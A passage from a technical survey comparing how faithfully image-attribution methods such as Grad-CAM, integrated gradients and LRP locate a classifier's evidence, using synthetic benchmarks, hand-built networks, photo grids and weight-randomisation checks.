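| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
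| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

An evenly spread map would have a mass fraction of about 0.03 for an average target and 0.16 for all objects.

Object size explains part of Grad-CAM's poor result. The network's last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 cells, each about 18 pixels wide on the 128-pixel images. Small targets cover 189 pixels on average, roughly a 14 by 14 square. Even a Grad-CAM map with a single bright cell, centred exactly on such a target, would have only about 38% of its score inside the target after bilinear enlargement. The limit for an average large target, about 26 pixels wide, would be 84%. On targets above 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy is as high as the plain gradient's, and Guided Grad-CAM overtakes integrated gradients on both measures.

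But Grad-CAM's mass fraction of 0.09 is far below these limits, so the coarse grid can't be the only cause. Arras and colleagues attribute the result to gradient averaging, which is especially harmful in this network. The question enters only after the last convolutional layer, so the 24 feature maps are the same for every question about a scene. The question can change only the weight Grad-CAM gives each whole map, so it can't select a location within a map. The target makes up 16% of the object pixels and receives about 28% of the Grad-CAM score that falls on objects, compared with 73% for integrated gradients.

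HiResCAM, which doesn't average the gradients, might do better, but the comparison didn't include it. Averaging loses no information on the last layer of a standard ResNet, so the CLEVR-XAI result is little evidence of how well Grad-CAM works there.

The scoring also widened the gap in mass fraction. To make the scores positive, Arras and colleagues selected a conversion that involved squaring for integrated gradients and most other per-pixel methods, but they did not square the Grad-CAM maps. Squaring gives high values more weight. If the scores inside a mask are all 3 and an equal number of scores outside are all 1, squaring raises the mass fraction from 0.75 to 0.9. Squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels, however, and integrated gradients also led on rank accuracy.

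The baseline also made a large difference. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 when the baseline was the average colour of the training images, which is close to the background grey, and 0.27 when it was black.

For the complex questions, Arras and colleagues made several masks of increasing size. The smallest contains only the objects that the question must identify uniquely, such as the ball in a question about what is to its left. The next also contains the last group of objects selected in working out the answer. A larger one includes every object selected at any step, and the largest includes all objects in the scene. The table leaves out counting questions, on which the network was less accurate.

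| Mask | Average share of image | Integrated gradients, mass / rank | Guided Grad-CAM, mass / rank | Grad-CAM, mass / rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniquely identified objects | 5% | 0.67 / 0.49 | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Plus last selected group | 6% | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.65 / 0.49 | 0.16 / 0.23 |
| Objects selected at any step | 12% | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.27 / 0.34 |
| All objects | 16% | 0.97 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.42 |

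Integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM score almost the same with the narrowest mask, but integrated gradients scores clearly higher with the widest. The narrow mask tests whether a map selects the right objects, while the wide one tests only whether it avoids the background.

One check supported using the object masks as ground truth. The masks leave out shadows, which might reveal an object's shape but not its colour. If the network relied heavily on shadows, the maps should match the masks better for colour questions than for other questions. For the three best methods, scores were at most 0.02 higher on colour questions.

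### Rules that involve several objects

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested whether attribution maps reveal the rule a network follows. Their images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter A or B, a 10 by 10 box and a 4 by 4 box. They trained a network on each of seven labelling rules. Two rules are simple, such as labelling an image 1 if the large box is present. The other five are complex. One requires both boxes, and in another the letter affects the label only if the small box is absent.

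Each network was tested on new images with every combination of objects that its rule covers, to verify that it had learned the rule. Some combinations differ by a single object, so near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects determine the label, but not which pixels of a box the network needs.

With simple rules, most methods, including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, placed more than half of their total score on the relevant objects on average. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Every method did worse with complex rules. The share for integrated gradients fell to just above one half, and the share for Grad-CAM dropped by more. Even the integrated gradients maps highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from them.

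Grad-CAM's larger drop may be partly due to the size of the small box, which all five complex rules depend on and neither simple rule does. The box covers 16 of the image's 4,096 pixels, or 0.4%, so a grid would need 16 by 16 cells for one cell to be the same size.

The masks also cannot represent absence. If a rule requires both boxes and an image has only one, the label is 0 because the other box is missing, but there are no pixels to mark for that box.

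Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. In the worst combination of objects, every method now placed far less than half of its score on the relevant objects, even with simple rules.

### Evidence for and against a class

The masks in CLEVR-XAI show where the evidence is, but not whether it counts for or against the answer. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) presents a benchmark for geoscience researchers that shows both. Each image is 65 by 65 pixels and contains circular and square frames, with a value of 1 on the frames and 0 elsewhere. The network must decide which kind of frame covers more pixels. If the answer is "circles", every pixel on a circular frame should have a positive score relative to a blank image, and every pixel on a square frame should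 have a negative one.

The researchers trained a convolutional network on 450,000 images so that it would learn the task almost perfectly. It correctly classified slightly more than 99% of 50,000 test images. The table gives the approximate correlation between the maps and the answer key for two example images.

| Method | Correlation with the answer key |
|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule in fully connected layers, αβ-rule in convolutional layers | 0.8 to 0.9 |
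| The same, with relevance spread evenly in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| LRP, αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 throughout | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Across many images, the first method also had the highest correlation and the last had the lowest. The last method is nearly the same version of LRP that came first in CLEVR-XAI. With α = 1 and β = 0, its rule gives every pixel the sign of the class score, so circles and squares both appear as positive evidence. This error heavily lowers the score against a signed mask but is undetectable with an unsigned one. The comparison didn't include Grad-CAM, which can't show negative evidence either.

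In a further test, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the frames became 0 and the background −1. They adjusted the network's first layer to compensate, which left every prediction unchanged. Input times gradient and integrated gradients, the latter still with a baseline of 0, gave the frames' interiors a score of zero. Moving the baseline to −1 would restore the original integrated gradients map.

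This answer key is valid only if the network counts every pixel of the frame, and high accuracy doesn't prove that it does. The area of a square frame follows from its outer width and the thickness of its sides, so a network could estimate the area from two opposite corners. If it did, a map that highlighted only those corners would be faithful to the network but correlate poorly with the mask.

### Networks with weights set by hand

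Zhang and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by setting the weights of the network themselves. Their main network finds the most common colour among several patches. It first has to recognise an exact colour, using only ordinary layers with ReLUs. For whole numbers v, i and N, the building blocks are

above_i(v) = ReLU(ReLU(v − i) − ReLU(v − i − 1))

equals_N(v) = ReLU(above_{N−1}(v) − above_N(v))

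The first is 1 if v is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. The second is therefore 1 only if v equals N. For N = 5, an input of 5 is above 4 but not above 5, which gives 1 − 0 = 1, while an input of 6 is above both and gives 0. A pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b matches the colour (R, G, B) if all three values match:

match = ReLU(equals_R(r) + equals_G(g) + equals_B(b) − 2)

Further layers add up the matches, so the class score for each colour is its number of pixels. Every pixel of the winning colour counts equally for the label, while pixels of the other colours count against it because the final softmax lowers the label's probability as other class scores rise. The shape of a patch doesn't affect the scores, so the network can't rely on corners.

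Each image has four patches in different colours on a nearly black background with the value (20, 20, 20). A random half of the pixels in each patch also have the background colour. Zhang and colleagues use an F-score that combines precision and recall over all pixels, not just borders. The speckle limits the score of a region-based map, because a map that fills a patch exactly has a recall of 1 but a precision of about 0.5, which gives an F-score of about 0.67.

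Integrated gradients failed to reach an F-score of 0.5 with a black baseline, (0, 0, 0), but did reach it with the true background colour. The two colours look almost the same, but the choice matters for two reasons. First, black is outside the set of colours the network was designed for, and the network has extra channels that respond unpredictably to such colours, to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar images. Second, a baseline equal to the background gives every background pixel a score of zero, which automatically improves precision.

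LIME's score depended on the segmentation method. It was below 0.5 with one standard algorithm, between 0.5 and 0.6 with LIME's default, Quick-Shift, and above 0.6 with SAM, a large pretrained segmentation network. The SAM score is close to the limit for maps that fill whole patches. DeepSHAP, which approximates a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. So it scored above 0.5 when signs were ignored, but below 0.5 for positive or negative evidence alone.

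When testing Grad-CAM, Zhang and colleagues blurred the mask to allow for its coarse map and considered only positive evidence. Grad-CAM then scored above 0.5, with high recall and lower precision. But in a ranking of eight methods by how well they found positive evidence, LIME came first, integrated gradients seventh and Grad-CAM last.

A second network counts the white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder when that count is divided by 30. Here black is the correct baseline, and integrated gradients, LRP and DeepSHAP matched the mask almost perfectly on nearly all images. Grad-CAM did better than a random map, but blurring again lowered its precision.

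Setting a network's weights by hand makes it possible to know exactly which evidence the network uses, but such a network doesn't behave quite like a trained one. Failure on it shows that an attribution method is flawed, but success doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a network trained on photographs.

### Corners, empty shapes and removable parts

With trained networks, shortcuts within a shape are again a problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a dataset of circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty. The shapes vary in colour, size, rotation and position, some are very small, and all are placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, and the scenes in the test images do not appear in the training images. Two older convolutional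 networks and two recent designs reached about 99% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the networks relied on the shapes, but not that they used every marked pixel. A small area around one corner of a filled square contains both a right angle and solid colour, which is enough to rule out the other five classes. Suppose the square is 100 pixels wide and a faithful map highlights a 10 by 10 patch at each corner. Domeniconi and colleagues compare maps with masks by cosine similarity, which for two areas is

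cosine similarity = |G ∩ P| / √(|G| × |P|)

The corner map has a cosine similarity of 400 / √(10,000 × 400), or 0.2. A loose 140 by 140 blob centred on the square scores 0.71, although nearly half of it is background. The mass fraction ranks them the other way, at 1 for the corner map and 0.51 for the blob. Cosine similarity, like IoU, gives higher scores to maps that fill the object.

The background visible inside the outline of an empty shape is evidence that the shape is empty, even though the scene it shows is irrelevant. Painting the inside of an empty square in the colour of its outline, for example, would turn it into a filled square, which belongs to another class. With a mask that marks only the outline, a highlight on the interior would count as an error.

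The main published result from this dataset is a ranking of evaluation metrics. Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten attribution methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++, and used the cosine similarities to check which metrics that need no mask agree best with the ground truth. Their own metric, ARCC, came first. They did not publish the similarities for the individual methods, so the dataset doesn't yet show whether per-pixel or region-based maps match the shapes better. They also took the class activation maps from the end of each network's shallowest stage, so the individual scores would not describe the usual last-layer maps.

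Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, go further and give each kind of shape its own importance. In one of their datasets, each image contains up to two circles, two squares and two crosses, and the network must predict a weighted sum of their counts, with weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The weights define how important each kind of shape is but not which of its pixels the network needs to recognise it. Miró-Nicolau et al. checked the ground truth by comparing it with LIME maps, which is circular if the ground truth is meant to test methods like LIME.

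FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-generated birds, relies less on assumptions because researchers can remove a part such as the beak and measure how the network's output changes. Domeniconi and colleagues describe its overall score as the average of three components. Completeness measures whether a map captures the parts the network needs. Correctness is the correlation between the importance a map gives each part and the change in output when that part is removed. Contrastivity tests whether the highlighted parts change appropriately when the map is made for another class.

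If a network ignores the bird's tail, removing the tail doesn't change the output, and a map that leaves the tail blank scores higher for it. Scoring against a fixed mask of the whole bird would instead lower that map's score. But the comparison is between parts, so it doesn't test whether a highlight follows a part's border or which pixels within the part matter. If either of two parts is enough for the label, removing one at a time can also make both appear unimportant, as with occlusion.

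### Background pixels that cancel noise

Even a background that contains no information about the label can help a network. Suppose an input x1 contains the useful signal s plus some noise d, while a second input x2 contains only the noise:

x1 = s + d and x2 = d

The second input can't predict anything by itself, but subtracting it from the first recovers the signal s exactly, since x1 − x2 = s. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. If s is 3 and d is 2, the inputs are 5 and 2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives them scores of 5 and −2, which add up to the output of 3.

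A mask based on the task would mark only x1 and count the score of x2 as a false positive. But the model uses x2, and replacing it with 0 would change the output from 3 to 5. The score is therefore correct if faithfulness is defined as the effect of an intervention. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, consider such a score misleading because many users want to know which parts of the data are related to the outcome. In their example, a model predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a measurement from an unaffected region to remove noise. A doctor could wrongly conclude that the disease involves the second region.

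The XAI-TRIS benchmark contains suppressors by design. Its 64-by-64-pixel images show tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris, in noise. In the simplest task, a T-shape near the top left indicates one class and an L-shape near the bottom right indicates the other. In the second, both shapes appear and the label depends on the combination of their signs. The third moves and rotates the shapes. Each task has a version with independent noise in every pixel and one with smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels share noise. In the smoothed version, pixels just outside a shape help a network estimate and remove the noise on top of it.

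Gjølbye and colleagues propose a method called PatternLocal to remove suppressors from a map. It starts with a simple linear approximation of the model around one image, for example from LIME. It then looks at similar images in the training data and asks how strongly each input varies together with the output ỹ of that approximation:

PatternLocal_i = Cov(x_i, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

Here the covariance and variance give more weight to images close to the one being explained, and the constant λ stabilises the result. In the two-input example, with λ = 0 and s independent of d, ỹ equals s. The covariance of x1 with s is the variance of s, so x1 scores 1. The covariance of x2 with s is zero, so x2, the suppressor, scores 0.

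The correction needs a large enough neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues derive a score of zero for the suppressor in a nonlinear example with three inputs, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. If it used only very similar images, the inputs would vary by small and nearly independent amounts, and the suppressor would again receive a nonzero score. PatternLocal also needs training images in which pixels in the same position show corresponding things, which is reasonable for brain scans in a standard position but not for photographs in general.

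The tests on XAI-TRIS used networks with at least 90% accuracy, and each method's settings were tuned to bring its maps as close as possible to the masks. The maps were then compared by their remaining distance from the masks and by the share of the attribution score outside the mask (one minus the mass fraction). PatternLocal clearly beat LIME, integrated gradients and the other attribution methods on the two harder tasks. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, however, two edge detectors that ignore the network did as well or better. The tetrominoes have sharp, straight borders, so a program that traces borders can match the mask without explaining the network's decision.

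The edge detectors lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, which have no clear edges. In the examples that Gjølbye and colleagues show, PatternLocal's highlights matched the lesions better than LIME's did, although the superpixels limited how closely either method could trace the lesions.

Both the tuning and the scoring in these tests favour maps that show where the evidence is over maps that show which pixels the network uses. PatternLocal's lower false-positive rate therefore doesn't mean it is more faithful to the network. If the network's noise correction failed on images from a new scanner, a developer might need to see the pixels that PatternLocal removes.

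### When each kind of method does better

Integrated gradients has done best on synthetic images with a uniform background and a baseline that matches it. Every background pixel then receives zero attribution, so the map is confined to the objects whether or not it reflects the classifier faithfully. CLEVR-XAI with a grey baseline nearly meets this condition, and the frames and the white-pixel counter meet it exactly. Integrated gradients did worse with a black baseline in CLEVR-XAI and with the coloured patches, which shows how much its results depend on the match. Photographs have no uniform background, so these benchmarks probably overstate how well integrated gradients separates an object from its surroundings in ordinary use.

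Region-based methods do better when the evidence forms a large, connected area and the score doesn't depend on exact borders, as with the blurred masks for Grad-CAM and the large targets in CLEVR-XAI. Superpixels can also follow a border closely if the colour changes there, which explains LIME's first place on the coloured patches. Class activation methods are at a disadvantage with small boxes, speckled masks and negative evidence, even when they find the general area well.

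Within CLEVR-XAI, whether Guided Grad-CAM or integrated gradients scores higher depends on these details. Integrated gradients has the higher mass fraction over all targets (0.71 versus 0.58), but Guided Grad-CAM has the higher one on large targets (0.83 versus 0.80). Neither the frames benchmark nor the XAI-TRIS comparison by Gjølbye and colleagues includes a class activation method, so their results can separate good per-pixel methods from poor ones but can't show whether per-pixel or class activation methods are more accurate.

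## Experiments that block or randomise parts of the model

Researchers know where the evidence is in a synthetic image, but a trained network may use only some of it. They can avoid this uncertainty by cutting every connection between part of an image and the class score. Any attribution in that part is then an error, even if it traces a bird perfectly. A map that leaves the blocked part blank passes this test but may still be wrong about the rest of the image.

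Other experiments replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. If a map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that Grad-CAM highlights hidden areas in random networks, also tested a trained network. They removed the last pooling layer of VGG-16, leaving final feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and trained the network on ImageNet. Throughout training, they kept the next layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero.

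The hidden part of the image is smaller than the area those nine rows cover because the receptive fields of the remaining cells extend into that area. The lowest usable row of cells is centred 72 pixels from the top, and its cells depend on pixels up to 98 rows further down. The network can therefore use the top 170 rows of pixels. The bottom 54 rows, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

With the block, the network still places the correct class among its five highest scores for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small drop to objects usually being centred in ImageNet images.

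They made two sets of 100 test images, with one image for each of 100 animal classes. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another photograph of the same class. For STACK-GEN, an image generator drew one animal stacked on another of its kind, and the researchers cropped the picture so that one of the two was mostly in the hidden strip. They measured

share in the hidden strip = ‖map in the strip‖ / ‖whole map‖

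where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Because of the square root, an evenly spread map gets 49% rather than 24%.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | a separate gradient for each cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | class score with the feature map as a mask | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | drop in class score without the feature map | 21.0% | 20.8% |
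| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, scaled by activation | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | weighted positive gradients | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | weights fitted to raise the class score | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern in the feature maps | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure the effect on the network's output directly but do only slightly better than Grad-CAM. A more accurate weight doesn't solve the problem, because a single weight for a whole feature map also applies to its hidden rows. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class score and does worse than an even spread. Results vary between images, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX.

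HiResCAM scores zero because the gradients of the blocked cells are zero, although its blank area also covers pixels that the network can use.

The test images are hard for methods that give each feature map a single weight, because a filter that responds to the upper animal will usually respond to the lower one too. Plain grass at the bottom of a photograph would probably receive less of the score. The comparison also includes no per-pixel methods. The plain gradient and integrated gradients would score exactly zero, since the slope for every hidden pixel is zero. Occlusion would also score zero, except where a window crosses the border of the strip.

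### Grids of four photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested both families of methods. They arranged ImageNet photographs in 2 by 2 grids of 448 by 448 pixels, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. They generated a map for the class of one photograph and calculated the share of positive scores that fell on that photograph. This share is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for an evenly spread one.

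They used three settings, which differ in how much the other photographs can influence the class score:

- In GridPG, short for grid pointing game, the network processes the whole grid as one image. The four photographs show different classes, but any of them can affect any class score.
- In DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the part of the network that turns feature maps into class scores. The other three photographs can't affect the result. Two opposite corners show the same class, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class.
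- In DiPart, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each head uses only the cells above its own photograph. Receptive fields can still reach a little way into the neighbouring photographs.

A faithful attribution method can still get a low GridPG score. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one photograph may raise the class score of the other breed, and a map that highlights both dogs would be faithful. DiFull rules out this influence. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) has since adapted GridPG to maps that are guaranteed to be stable under small changes to the image.

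### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM is usually applied at the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the short part of the network after that layer, while integrated gradients explains the whole network. Rao and colleagues removed this difference by applying every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the final convolutional layer. For the middle and final layers, they treated the feature maps as the input image and enlarged the resulting map.

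The 2022 paper covers VGG11 and ResNet-18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) found the same trends on five more convolutional networks. Both papers present the scores as plots, so the table describes their level in words.

| Method and setting | Input | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, GridPG | little better than 0.25 | better, but still poor | high, similar to Grad-CAM |
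| Occlusion, GridPG | good on about half the grids | better than at the input | high, similar to Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM, GridPG | median below 0.25 | poor | high |
| Integrated gradients, DiFull | 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Occlusion, DiFull | close to 1 | slightly lower | slightly lower |
| Grad-CAM, DiFull | very poor | poor | lower than on GridPG |

Grad-CAM clearly outscores integrated gradients on GridPG when each is applied at its usual layer. When both are applied at the final layer, they score about the same, and at the input Grad-CAM does no better than integrated gradients. The choice of layer therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap.

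For the ResNets, the tie at the final layer follows from the formulas. That layer feeds into global average pooling and a single linear layer, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same map as Grad-CAM, apart from a constant factor and the negative scores, which GridPG ignores. The VGG networks have several fully connected layers at this point, so the similarity there is an experimental result.

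Moving integrated gradients to the final layer also loses the fine detail that is the reason for choosing it. On a 448-pixel grid, the last layer of a ResNet has 14 by 14 cells, so the map is as coarse as Grad-CAM's, and it leaves the convolutional layers unexplained. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which maps computed near the input cover more of the network in finer detail but locate the right photograph less well.

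The DiFull gap instead comes from Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients. With both methods at the final layer, integrated gradients gives almost nothing to the disconnected photographs, while Grad-CAM highlights both photographs of the repeated class. If the two look equally typical of the class, only about half of the score can go to the connected one. Averaging causes the same error in the masked VGG-16. Layer-CAM, a class activation method that skips the averaging, doesn't make this error.

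DiPart gives nearly the same results as DiFull, except that gradient-based maps extend slightly across the borders between photographs. RISE does poorly in all three settings because it gives equal credit to every pixel that a random mask leaves visible.

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) independently found the same pattern as GridPG. It used mosaics of four photographs, two of them from the target class, so an evenly spread map scores 0.5. The study compared six methods, each at its usual layer, on three convolutional networks. Grad-CAM and LRP were consistently reliable, while the maps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients hardly depended on the class. This design can't reveal the error that Grad-CAM makes on DiFull, because both photographs of the target class contribute to the class score.

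### What smoothing recovers

The noisy maps that integrated gradients produces at the input layer contain more information about location than their GridPG scores suggest. Rao and colleagues blurred the maps with a Gaussian filter K pixels wide, with a standard deviation of K/4. On VGG11, blurring with K = 257 was enough for integrated gradients at the input to outperform Grad-CAM at the final layer.

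Blurring helps partly because it lets neighbouring positive and negative scores cancel before GridPG discards the negative ones. Suppose each pair of neighbouring pixels has scores of 3 and −2 in the target photograph, and 2 and −3 in the other three. Without blurring, the target gets 3 / (3 + 2 + 2 + 2), or 0.33. Averaging each pair first gives 0.5 in the target and −0.5 elsewhere, which raises the result to 1.

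Rao and colleagues also checked whether integrated gradients at the input and Grad-CAM at the final layer succeed and fail on the same grids. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods' GridPG scores.

| Network | No blur | K = 17 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
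| ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The agreement peaks at K = 129, where the standard deviation of the blur is about 32 pixels, the width of one cell in a ResNet's last layer. Smoothing thus makes integrated gradients about as good as Grad-CAM at finding the right photograph, but it removes the fine detail. It also spreads some of the score across the borders between photographs, which slightly lowers the DiFull results.

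Input times gradient improved in the same way on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which centres a layer's values on zero and so makes the signs of individual contributions less meaningful. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, the blur again brought no consistent improvement.

### Why LRP's high scores need care

In the 2023 paper, LRP scored well on GridPG at every layer, including the input, when it used a rule that passes relevance only through positive contributions. Under this rule, the signs assigned at the final layer persist down to the pixels, so the good localization at the input comes largely from the final layer. Versions that gave positive contributions little or no extra weight did poorly at the input.

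Rao and colleagues also showed that the successful rule can fail on DiFull. They added a layer with two extra neurons, one holding the summed activations from the disconnected photographs and the other holding the negative of that sum. The two cancel in the next layer, so the network's outputs don't change. But the rule ignores the negative neuron. If the real evidence contributes 5 and the positive neuron 100, then 100/105 of the relevance, or 95%, goes to photographs that have no influence on the class score. The network is contrived, but it proves that a good result on one network need not carry over to another that computes the same function.

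### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on a network's weights at all. They started with Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomised its weights block by block from the output to the input. After each of the 17 steps, they compared the new map with the original. They also randomised single layers and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

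The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not visibly change, even when the entire network was random. This agrees with the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, which Adebayo and colleagues counted as a pass.

However, whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how the maps are compared. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness and patterns of two images in small windows. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often blank over large areas, which may be enough to keep SSIM high.

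For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depends on whether the scores keep their signs. The outline of a bird remained recognisable after several blocks were randomised, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. The correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same early drop for integrated gradients on an Inception network.

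The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. If a bright pixel's slope changes from 2 to −2, its score changes sign but keeps its size. On images of white digits on black, background pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so even a random network produces a digit-shaped map. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP also preserves the structure of a bird after several blocks are randomised.

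Random filters can produce edges in a gradient map even when the gradient is not multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding filter positions are active. This pattern is constant within a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map.

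In a second experiment, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Such a network has learned nothing general about what distinguishes a 0 from other digits. Its plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed considerably from those of a normally trained network. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the digit remained visible in the integrated gradients map, although many scores had changed sign.

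Adebayo and colleagues found that multiplying a photograph by the output of an edge detector produces an image very similar to some attribution maps. A sharp outline is therefore poor evidence that a map explains the classifier.

Grad-CAM and integrated gradients have opposite weaknesses in these experiments. Grad-CAM maps depend on the network's weights but can highlight areas that have no influence on the output. Integrated gradients leaves those areas blank, but elsewhere it can outline the object regardless of what the network has learned.

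### Objections to the randomisation checks

The outcome depends partly on the task. If a photograph contains one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, and their maps will look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images that combine two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. The trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object and clearly differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the check.

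Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the checks to rank methods. One of their arguments concerns the SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average. With variances of 0.1 and a C of 0.0009, the usual choice for values between 0 and 1, the factor is then about 0.004. A method that outputs pure noise would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps the plain gradient pass.

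Their other main argument is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layers above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations through random weights, and the strong ones are at least ten times as large. When the total contribution of the strong activations is positive, that of the weak ones exceeds it in at most about 3% of cases.

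Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map also barely changed, as it should if the network still computes nearly the same thing.

The rankings also conflict with those from pixel-removal tests. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the class score much faster than the plain gradient, input times gradient or integrated gradients did. Guided backpropagation may have done well because blurring its highest-scoring patches removed strong edges, as may also be true of the deletion results of Hartley and colleagues. Binder and colleagues call such tests imperfect,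 because blurred patches also make an image less realistic.

They accept that changing a network's weights should change its maps, and recommend using the check only as a yes-or-no test. Guided backpropagation still fails that test on ordinary photographs. Its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random, so intact lower layers can't explain the result. Its success on images with two objects shows that its maps can depend on the weights in some tasks, but a user looking at a single photograph can't tell how much of the map does.

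The check is still used on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of a vision transformer and treats the low similarity between the maps from before and after as a sign that the original highlights show what the model uses. Low similarity alone can't establish that, because maps of random noise would also have low similarity.

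## Photographs and medical scans with human-drawn outlines

People mostly use attribution maps on ordinary classifiers and real pictures, where nobody has arranged the evidence in advance. Researchers usually compare these maps with human-drawn outlines. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues call such an outline a proxy because it marks the object, not the evidence the classifier used.

### What the annotators marked

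| Collection | Images | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S | ImageNet photographs | mask of the labelled object |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | photographs of 20 kinds of object | masks and boxes |
| Semantic Boundaries Dataset | photographs | contour pixels, each with a class label |
| RIVAL10 | about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in 10 classes | masks of the object and of 18 attributes, such as beaks and wheels |
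| CheXpert test set | 668 chest X-rays | radiologists' outlines of ten findings |
| Kvasir-SEG | 1,000 endoscopic images of polyps | masks drawn by a doctor and checked by a gastroenterologist |

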